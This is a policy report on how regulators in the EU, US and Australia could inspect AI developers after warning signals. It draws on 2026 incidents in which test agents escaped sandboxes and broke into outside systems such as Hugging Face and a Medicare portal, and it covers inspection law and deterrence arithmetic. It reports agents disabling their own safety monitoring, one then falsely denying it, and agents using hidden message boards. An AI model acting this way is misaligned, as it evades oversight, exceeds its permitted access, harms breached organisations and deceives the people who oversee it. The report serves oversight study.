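# Triggered inspections of AI developers after warning signals

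## Kinds of inspection, and the AI incidents of 2026 that raised the question

A triggered inspection, or for-cause inspection, is an official examination of a company prompted by signs of a problem there. Such inspections are common and long established. Inspectors visit a cannery after a run of food poisonings, for example, and supervisors examine a bank because of a strange figure in its quarterly return. The trigger is a warning signal, meaning an event, report or measurement that makes a serious violation or danger at the company seem more likely than before.

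In 2026, triggered inspections became a practical question for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the leading edge (several laws define them by the computing power they use in training). Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other people's computer systems, though nobody at either company had ordered a break-in. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps on its own, running programs and using networks. Several governments then had to decide how to respond to the break-ins, and most had no routine procedure for sending inspectors.

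### Three ways of choosing whom to visit

Inspections can be scheduled, random or triggered. A scheduled inspection happens on a date, or at an interval, that the company knows in advance. In a random inspection, chance decides the target or the date, so even a company with a spotless record may be inspected. A triggered inspection follows a specific warning signal. Agencies can also combine these methods, for instance by selecting companies at random but giving those with recent accidents a higher chance of selection.

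Whether the company hears about the visit beforehand is a separate choice. It is easy to assume that "triggered" means "surprise", but any of the three can come with notice or without it:

| | With notice | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| **Scheduled** | A yearly examination on a date both sides have in the diary | One examination a year, on a day the company learns when inspectors arrive |
| **Random** | A lottery picks the company, and the agency writes two weeks ahead | A lottery picks the company, and inspectors arrive that morning |
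| **Triggered** | After an accident report, the agency and the company agree a date | After an employee's tip, inspectors arrive with no warning |

A study that compares surprise visits with announced ones (the table's columns) provides little evidence about whether warning signals are a good way to choose targets (the rows).

### Inspections, audits and model evaluations

Three activities go by similar names in writing on AI but differ in who conducts them and what they examine. In an inspection, officials examine a company's records, systems and staff, and sometimes its buildings. In an audit, a third party checks a company's claims against an existing standard. A model evaluation tests how a model behaves, so it can show that a model is good at hacking but not that an engineer saw an alarm in June and let the test continue.

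OpenAI's handling of its first incident is hard to classify. In a statement of 21 July and its later updates, OpenAI (2026) said that it had brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its reconstruction of events, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. METR and Redwood published their own findings. This was outside scrutiny, but it was not an inspection, because OpenAI chose the examiners and no official took part. It was not quite an audit either, because the reviewers were reconstructing an accident rather than checking against a standard.

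Short of visiting a company, regulators can also send it an information request, a formal letter that requires it to hand over documents or answer questions. Most of the official action in 2026 took that form.

### Detection and deterrence

Inspections are meant to find and discourage violations, as well as get faults corrected. The detection rate is the share of existing violations that an inspection finds. If a company is breaking ten rules and the inspectors catch four, the rate is 40%. This differs from the share of visits that find a violation. An agency that visits only companies that have had a fire will find something wrong nearly every time, but it won't know what it missed there or at the companies it never visited.

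Deterrence is the reduction in violations that comes from the prospect of being caught and punished. A toy calculation gives the idea. Suppose a company saves $10 million by skipping a safety measure that the law requires, and the fine is $100 million. If *p* is the chance of an inspection and *d* the chance that the inspection finds the violation, then

expected fine = *p* × *d* × $100 million.

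With *p* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.5, the expected fine is $10 million, the same amount the company saved. If either number is higher, the company loses money on average by taking the shortcut.

In a purely triggered system, *p* depends on the chance that a violation produces a signal that reaches the agency and the chance that the agency acts on that signal. If the first chance is near zero, even a large fine and excellent inspectors make almost no difference.

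This calculation leaves out several things. Companies act on their own guess at the odds, and they fear bad publicity as well as fines. They also break rules by accident, which a fine can't directly discourage, though it may persuade a company to spend more on prevention. The incidents of 2026 were accidents of this kind, so they are mostly relevant to detection, meaning who noticed, how soon, and whether the news became public.

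### July: Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had detected and contained an intrusion into its systems by an AI agent. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Several of them had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and had escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet.

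So the victim noticed the break-in first. OpenAI, though, had been getting hints for weeks, and the company set many of them out itself in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a full technical report:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
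- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- **5 July.** The agents' activity had knocked out an internal service the day before, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The team made repairs and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant.
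- **11 July.** Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- **19 July.** Another alert set off the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity. On 20 July OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face's announcement, and by the next day it had told Hugging Face and the public.

OpenAI also notified the maker of the software its models had exploited, and reported to its own Safety and Security Committee. Neither of its two accounts mentions informing a public authority, though it may have done so. The first official step on record in this case is the European one in the autumn, described below.

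There were at least three warnings inside OpenAI before the break-in, and none of them was shared outside the company. The first public signal came from the victim, and for five days nobody outside OpenAI could link it to a company. An inspectorate relying on public signals could have begun inspecting OpenAI on 21 July at the earliest, about eight weeks after an internal team first saw something odd. By then the company had begun stopping the test runs.

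### July: three organisations and Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement served as a warning signal for a competitor, Anthropic. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing the records of all 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests to see whether its Claude models had ever reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found suspicious records that day and halted all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

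Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environments. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic stresses that this was closer to an operational failure than to a model pursuing its own aims. It also concedes that real-time monitoring, or a more thorough reading of the logs, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

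Anthropic was the first to notice, about three months after the earliest incident. It told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Elsewhere, a public software registry's automatic defences had removed a malicious package uploaded by one of the models, and Anthropic later explained to the registry what it was. Like OpenAI's statements, Anthropic's account mentions no public authority, but it does mention plans for an independent review by METR.

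This case is harder for a signal-based system than the first. For three months no victim complained and no alarm went off inside the company, so an agency waiting for either would have had nothing to act on. The case came to light because of an accident at a different company that worked in a similar way. To catch cases like this one, regulators may have to treat a serious incident at one developer as a reason to look at the others.

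### September: the Medicare portal

The third case has the best-documented timeline, because the Australian government had to table almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, did not notice. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June; the time difference with the United States probably explains the discrepancy.

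OpenAI's security team had the incident on record by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Two weeks earlier, on 28 July, the company had said that its review so far had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. That statement is compatible with the later finding, since OpenAI said in September that it had no evidence of access to patient records. But the sequence shows how much a company's understanding of its own accidents can change during a review.

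OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, which brought its share of the delay to 83 days. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The government added more than a week to the delay, as word didn't reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's own AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email.

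The public heard about the breach in late September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Albanese raised it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure. It added that three other government systems were potentially compromised. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) also reported his complaint that the company had taken too long.

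The authorities ordered a rapid review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran with the cyber security and AI agencies and with Services Australia itself. The title of PM&C's *Terms of Reference* describes a review of "Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident", so this was an examination of how the government coped rather than an inspection of OpenAI.

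On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the recommendations include considering mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents and options for a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that "significant penalties" are planned alongside it. These measures are still only plans, though legislation could follow in 2027.

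### Faults with no outside victim

In the fourth disclosure, on 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Neither case involved an outside victim.

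The Hugging Face incident involved a second party with its own logs and its own reasons to speak up. The imagined case would have no second party, so an outside authority would depend on the developer's report, an employee's tip or a visit made for some other reason. Such a fault would also damage the monitoring system that is meant to produce warnings, and an inspector who later asked for its records might find that relevant ones were missing.

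### What the authorities have done so far

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises those providers and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Both summer breaches became public just before that date, which made them the obvious first test of those powers.

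Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), reports that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal information requests. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to the European Commission, the panel, a group of independent experts, was holding a special meeting that day on incidents of loss of control. In Dublin on 14 October Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the companies that Euronews identified.

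Euronews called this an investigation, but the Commission has been more careful with the word. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic were in preparation and could open that month or in January. Asked about this, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The latest account, Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates from 6 December and reports no formal opening. It says the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and wanted to know whether they had hit any organisation based in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers accidents during internal testing.

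The European case counts as triggered because specific incidents set it off, but it has so far been conducted in writing, without a visit. Neither the companies' accounts nor the reporting on the Australian and European responses describes an official entering the premises of OpenAI or Anthropic because of these incidents.

The closest thing to an entry into an AI developer's premises happened in France, where prosecutors reportedly searched the Paris offices of the social network X early in 2026. X belongs to the same group as xAI, which develops the Grok models, and the prosecutors were interested in Grok's output, among other things. But they were looking for evidence of crimes connected with a social network, not checking how a developer contains and tests its models.

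## What regulators may demand today, and when they may enter

The European Commission used the mildest of its powers when it sent letters to AI developers in 2026. EU law also allows officials to examine a model from the inside and, for some products, to enter a company's offices without warning. The United States has no comparable statute for AI. Its federal agencies draw on consumer protection and export law, while the states mostly rely on what companies report about themselves.

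### The EU's powers over models

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is the trained network, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. A system is a product that includes a model, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. The AI Office supervises the big developers' models and systems, but only its powers over systems include a right to enter buildings.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers over models, in order of increasing severity. Under Article 91, the Office can demand information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data, without suspecting wrongdoing. Its first requests went well beyond the companies with known break-ins. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies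 in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. According to Constantin, one topic was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. These requests were closer to a general survey than to a triggered inspection, although they came soon after the summer's incidents. According to Stanciuc, the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins themselves came in October.

Under *Article 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Office can evaluate a model directly on either of two grounds. The first is that the answers to its information requests were not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. A systemic risk is one from the most capable models that could spread widely through the EU's market or society. The Office can use the second ground without first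 finding that the answers to its information requests were insufficient. On either ground, it has to consult the board of member states before evaluating the model.

Article 93 lets the Office require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the market. It also lets a provider offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding.

The Act is vague about what "access" to a model means. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Officials may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They may ask to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. They may also ask for every level of access the company gives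 its own employees.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is presumably because a company that could read the logs would learn which tests the officials ran and could prepare its next model for them. But unlogged, employee-level access to a model's weights is itself a security weakness, and a developer that has just had a break-in has good reason to record everything.

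In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. It can also request information and evaluate models before opening proceedings, so the lack of formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic by early December did not limit what the Office could ask them for.

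Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to misleading answers. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That matches a figure in Article 99, which deals with AI systems, so a mix-up between the two articles may explain the difference.

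These powers give the Office much more control over a model than over the people who run it. If the Office wanted to know why OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, it could demand the written record of that decision and fine OpenAI for a misleading reply. But Articles 91 to 93 do not allow officials to enter OpenAI's premises, copy the staff's messages or question them on the spot.

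### Entry under Article 75a

They can do that for AI systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 75a to the AI Act. The article applies to systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would normally include ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude apps, and to AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems that belong to certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and some systems used by police forces, banks and courts.

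| | Models (Articles 91 to 93) | Systems (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents and information** | Yes | Yes |
| **Technical access** | Yes, up to weights and employee-level tools | Yes, with explanations from the company |
| **Entering premises** | No | Yes, within the EU |
| **Questioning staff during a visit** | No | Yes, and officials may record the answers |
| **Sealing rooms and records** | No | Yes, for as long as the inspection needs it |
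| **Order to preserve data** | No express power | Yes |
| **Highest fine for refusal** | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same, plus penalties for each day of delay |

The power to order a company to preserve data could matter as much as the right of entry, because much of the evidence about an AI incident consists of logs, which companies may routinely delete.

These inspections may be unannounced. Article 75a borrows its entry powers from EU product-safety law, and Article 14(4)(d) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) includes "unannounced on-site inspections". The Office must tell the national authority beforehand, but it does not have to tell the company what the visit is about until the inspection takes place.

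The same product-safety law also gives companies at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a "measure, decision or order", and the Digital Omnibus extends that right to the AI Office's cases. Read literally, this could entitle a company to two weeks' notice of a surprise visit. The power is too new for anyone to be sure, but judges will probably reject that reading, because it would make the word "unannounced" meaningless and because the right to comment has an exception for urgent cases.

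In some EU countries, the Office needs a judge's permission to enter business premises. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the Office suspects an infringement and how serious it would be, but may not demand the Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision to inspect is lawful. If the company obstructs the visit, the Office can get help from the police.

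An early EU draft required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The member states made this optional, and the final law kept the change. But if a national authority has good reasons to suspect a violation and asks the Office to act, the Office must still answer within four months whether it will use its powers, which is about twice the time between the first odd sign inside OpenAI and the public disclosure of the Hugging Face incident.

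### Where the European powers run out

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act's duties apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But officials may enter premises only within the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin and headquarters in San Francisco. Officials could enter the Dublin offices and examine data there "irrespective of the medium" that holds it, and they may also inspect remotely, but they couldn't enter the rooms in San Francisco where engineers run the tests. The companies' lawyers would surely contest any claim that a login in Dublin entitles officials to files on a server in California.

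The right of entry also comes with the rules for AI systems, while the duties most relevant to a break-in by an AI agent, such as assessing systemic risks and securing the model, fall on providers of models. The main requirements for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so an on-site inspection today would have to concern something else, such as a banned practice or a transparency rule. Evidence about a model found during such an inspection might still be usable, because Article 75a restricts the use of information only to the purposes of the AI Act as a whole. But competition cases show that entering on a pretext would be risky for the Office.

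The most immediate dispute is whether the Act covers research. It exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for such work. Both summer incidents happened during internal tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and called it a stretch to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports a middle position from a Commission official, who said that the Commission won't police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

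The Act's wording gives each side some support. Scannell's reading fits the definition of a model, and the drafters plainly didn't have escaping agents in mind. On the Commission's side, Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would add little if the Act covered nothing before release. The exemption for testing also excludes tests "in real world conditions", but that exclusion fits an agent accidentally loose on the internet poorly, because the Act defines such tests as deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose. Scholars had already warned in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) that the research exceptions protect less than their names suggest.

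A frontier developer's riskiest work may well take place before release, when safeguards are off and the model's abilities are still unknown. If the exemption covers all of this work, as it would under the narrow reading, the Office could examine a finished model, including its weights, but could do nothing if an unfinished model escaped during a test.

### How much suspicion a European raid requires

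European Commission officials have made surprise inspections under EU competition law for decades. In these "dawn raids", they enter the offices of companies they suspect of fixing prices and copy their files. The powers in Article 75a closely resemble those for dawn raids, including the limits on what a national judge may ask.

The competition rules allow "all necessary inspections" and mention no threshold of suspicion. The EU's courts supplied one. Before it enters, the Commission must have sufficiently serious indications that an infringement has taken place. It doesn't need proof, since finding proof is the purpose of the raid. But the indications limit what the officials may look for, and judges have enforced this:

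- **Nexans (2012).** The Commission had grounds to suspect makers of high-voltage underwater and underground cables. The General Court ruled that this did not justify a search covering all electric cables.
- **Deutsche Bahn (2015).** Before a raid on one subject, the Commission had briefed its inspectors about a separate complaint, and they came back with documents about it. The Court of Justice annulled the later inspection decisions that resulted.
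- **Casino and Intermarché (2023).** Suppliers had told the Commission about possible collusion between French supermarket groups, but officials had made no proper record of the interviews. The Court of Justice annulled the inspection decisions.
- **Michelin (2025).** The Commission's suspicions of tyre makers drew on what the companies had said publicly in calls with investors. The General Court accepted this for most of the suspected infringement, but annulled the decision for one period where the indications were too thin.

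If judges apply the same standard to AI, the AI Office will have to treat warning signals as evidence from the day they arrive. A phone call from a worried engineer could justify an inspection, but only if the official who took it wrote it down. Public statements can be enough, which helps because most of what outsiders knew about the 2026 incidents came from the companies' own posts. A signal about one safety failure wouldn't justify a search through everything else.

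It is unclear whether the Office must suspect a violation before it inspects a developer under Article 75a. The article's entry powers come from product-safety law, under which officials routinely check goods according to a plan, without suspecting the particular manufacturer. The Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a violation to open a formal investigation, but it may use its inspection powers before then. The wording alone seems to allow random inspections, but a judge who had to authorise one might well refuse if the Office could not say what it suspected.

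### What American regulators can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is running the most intrusive US inquiry so far. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), which broke the news, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing material and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

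The request for marketing material suggests the limits of this approach. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can ask whether a company misled its customers about safety. It has no rules on how to contain a model during a test. It also cannot fine a company simply for ignoring a subpoena. It has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, which the company can contest.

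The FTC needs little justification to demand information from a company. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may do so on mere suspicion, or just to reassure itself that the company is obeying the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry.

Three states have passed laws specifically about frontier developers, and all three depend heavily on disclosure:

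- **California.** SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, the use of models inside the company. They must report critical safety incidents, the serious events that the law lists, within 15 days. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation and has general subpoena powers under older state law. SB 53 adds no right to enter premises or test a model.
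- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration is already open, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, but like SB 53 it relies on reports and penalties, not on a right of entry.
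- **Illinois.** SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require a yearly independent audit of large developers, a first for a US state according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These will be scheduled audits, not triggered inspections.

Two further proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the Secure AI Act, are still bills, so no agency can use them.

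A state official who received an alarming incident report could therefore write back, issue a subpoena or go to court. The official would need the developer's consent or some other legal basis to enter its premises the next day.

### Stopping a model without inspecting it

The federal government has shown that it can act quickly by other means. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Department of Commerce. The order, issued on national security grounds, affected users in Europe and elsewhere (China Daily, 2026). The department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands abroad. Access returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

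The government did not act under an AI inspection statute, because none exists. Export law lets the department demand and inspect a company's records to enforce export rules, but it gives inspectors no standard for how safely a developer must test or contain its models. The government imposed the harshest remedy first, and the public never saw findings that would justify it or explain why it ended.

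The EU's interim measures could have a similar effect, but the Commission would first have to make a prima facie finding that the company broke the AI Act, and the company could challenge the decision in court. In the US, Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies.

### Warrants in the United States

If Congress created an AI inspectorate, the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would restrict how it entered workplaces. The leading case is Marshall v. Barlow's (1978). An inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, asked to look around an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the business had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court sided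 with him by five votes to three.

The Court held that an agency can get an inspection warrant either by presenting specific evidence of an existing violation or by showing that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in an industry or the time since the last visit. It did not require the kind of evidence that police need to search a home for drugs.

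Under US law, triggered inspections rely on specific evidence, while random and scheduled ones need a neutral plan. The neutral-plan option makes US law more open to random visits than EU competition law, which has no equivalent.

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July 2026 would probably have been specific enough evidence for a warrant to inspect OpenAI, if a statute had made the lapse a violation. It would have been weak evidence against Anthropic, so to inspect Anthropic as well, an agency would have needed a neutral plan, adopted in advance, for inspecting every developer running similar tests.

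The Court noted that an agency can apply for a warrant without telling the company, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced with one. It also expected most businesses to consent to inspection without a warrant.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed on how far a triggered inspection may extend. In Burkart Randall v. Marshall (1980), one court allowed OSHA to inspect a whole plant based on employees' complaints. In Donovan v. Sarasota Concrete (1982), another held that a complaint about particular hazards generally justified a search for those hazards only. The difference could be large for an AI developer, since a reported fault in one test environment may be isolated or may be part of a company-wide problem with monitoring.

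Closely regulated industries are the main exception to the warrant rule, on the theory that someone who enters a business with a long history of government supervision can't expect much privacy there. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, although they need licences and must follow many rules.

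AI developers would struggle to qualify as a closely regulated industry on the basis of history, because they have only a few recent disclosure laws to comply with. The argument from danger might be stronger, since one of the Court's reasons for excluding hotels in Patel was that running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. A statute allowing entry without a warrant would still have to meet the conditions in New York v. Burger (1987). The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and surprise entry must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also give owners notice that inspections will happen and limit their time, place and scope, so that inspectors can't choose arbitrarily whom to visit.

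## The case for inspecting when a warning appears

The first argument for waiting for a warning, rather than visiting every AI developer in turn, is that too few people can do the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how much effort two early reviews took. In March 2026, one METR evaluator spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own agents. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

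The main difficulty is how much there is to examine at each company, rather than the number of companies. The EU sent its first information requests to a little over 30 companies. A modest agency could visit 30 a year, but it could not examine everything inside them.

Suppose that developers are running 100 large test programmes, two of which have a serious containment fault, and that an agency can examine six programmes a year. If it picks the six at random, it will find a faulty one about once every eight years. Now suppose a faulty programme produces a visible warning half the time, and 5% of the sound ones produce a false alarm. In a typical year the agency will receive about six warnings, one of them genuine. With the same staff, it can follow up all six and find about one faulty programme a year.

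These numbers are invented, but the advantage holds as long as serious faults are rare and warnings are more common where the faults are. If half of all programmes were faulty, following warnings would find less than twice as many faulty programmes as a lottery. Other industries have some evidence on how well warnings pick out real violators. The agency in the example also misses the second faulty programme, however good its inspectors are, because that programme gave no warning.

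Another reason to inspect when a warning appears is that evidence can be lost over time. Developers often deploy new models internally, give agents new tools and change their monitoring, so an inspector who arrives a year after a fault may find a different system. By then the company may have deleted the logs, and engineers may have forgotten why they ignored an alert. Arriving quickly doesn't guarantee access, though. METR and Redwood arrived within weeks, but they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

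Fairness is another reason to inspect after a warning. A serious inspection exposes trade secrets and employees' messages, so a developer may reasonably ask for a justification. A known break-in by one of its agents is a better justification than random selection. The warning also suggests how far the inspection should go. An escape from one test environment justifies a close look at that environment and its safeguards, but not at the company's hiring plans.

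The EU's AI Act partly follows this reasoning. The scientific panel needs only a "reason to suspect" a specific danger from a model to alert the AI Office, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), though the danger must be one for the EU as a whole.

### Who wants inspections to follow warnings

Charnock and colleagues support what they call event-based assessments. Developers and evaluators would agree in advance on the events that call for a review, such as a big jump in a model's abilities, a change in what agents are allowed to do, a serious incident or a failed safety control. This would send scarce evaluators where they are most useful, and the size of each review could match the event.

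They are writing about outside experts whom a developer agrees to admit, not officials with legal powers. They don't want events to be the main reason for a review, and would rather have evaluators at the company continuously, so that people who already know the systems can carry out targeted investigations after serious incidents. Until that is feasible, they recommend periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events.

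The reservations about relying on events are convincing. Many of the events are visible only inside the company, so evaluators depend on the developer to report them. The evaluators and the developer may disagree about whether an event counts as a trigger, and some triggers come only after the harm. An inspectorate with legal powers could settle these disagreements itself, but it would still need someone to tell it that an event had happened.

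A warning could come from an employee. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They recommend that governments reward and protect people who report violations of AI rules, and let them report anonymously. An office that collected such tips would need a way to follow them up, and a triggered inspection is the obvious one.

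The other main advocates write about treaties between countries. None of these authors would rely on warnings alone.

### Harrington's model

A company's record can serve as a warning signal. The economist Winston Harrington worked out the theory in 1988 to explain why most US firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, although regulators rarely fined those that didn't. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) repeats his example of Connecticut, which in an average year recorded about 800 violations and imposed 21 penalties, averaging $221 each.

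Harrington's explanation was that regulators treat firms differently depending on their past behaviour. Suppose that compliance costs a firm $10 million a year, the fine is $40 million, and an inspection always catches a violator. If every firm has a 22.5% chance of being inspected each year, the expected fine is $9 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so no firm complies.

Now suppose the agency divides the firms into two groups. It inspects ordinary firms at a rate of 10% and moves any violator it catches into a watched group, which it inspects at a rate of 60%. When it inspects a watched firm and finds it compliant, it returns the firm to the ordinary group half the time.

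| | Ordinary firms | Watched firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of inspection in a year** | 10% | 60% |
| **Expected fine for a violator** | $4 million | $24 million |
| **Cost of complying** | $10 million | $10 million |
| **What the firms do** | Violate | Comply |
| **Share of all firms** | 75% | 25% |

The shares in the last row follow from how firms move between the groups. Each year 10% of ordinary firms get caught and join the watched group, while 30% of watched firms (half of the 60% that inspectors visit) leave it. The two flows balance when there are three ordinary firms for every watched one. With 100 firms, the agency then makes 7.5 inspections in the ordinary group and 15 in the watched group. The total is 22.5, the same as before, but a quarter of the firms now comply.

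With these numbers, however, a cruder policy works much better. With the same number of inspections, the agency could ignore records and inspect only a fixed list of just under 90 of the 100 firms, at a rate just over 25%. Every firm on the list would comply, because its expected fine would be slightly more than $10 million. The improvement in the first example comes from concentrating inspections on some firms, and a firm's record isn't the best way to choose them when the fine is four times the cost of complying.

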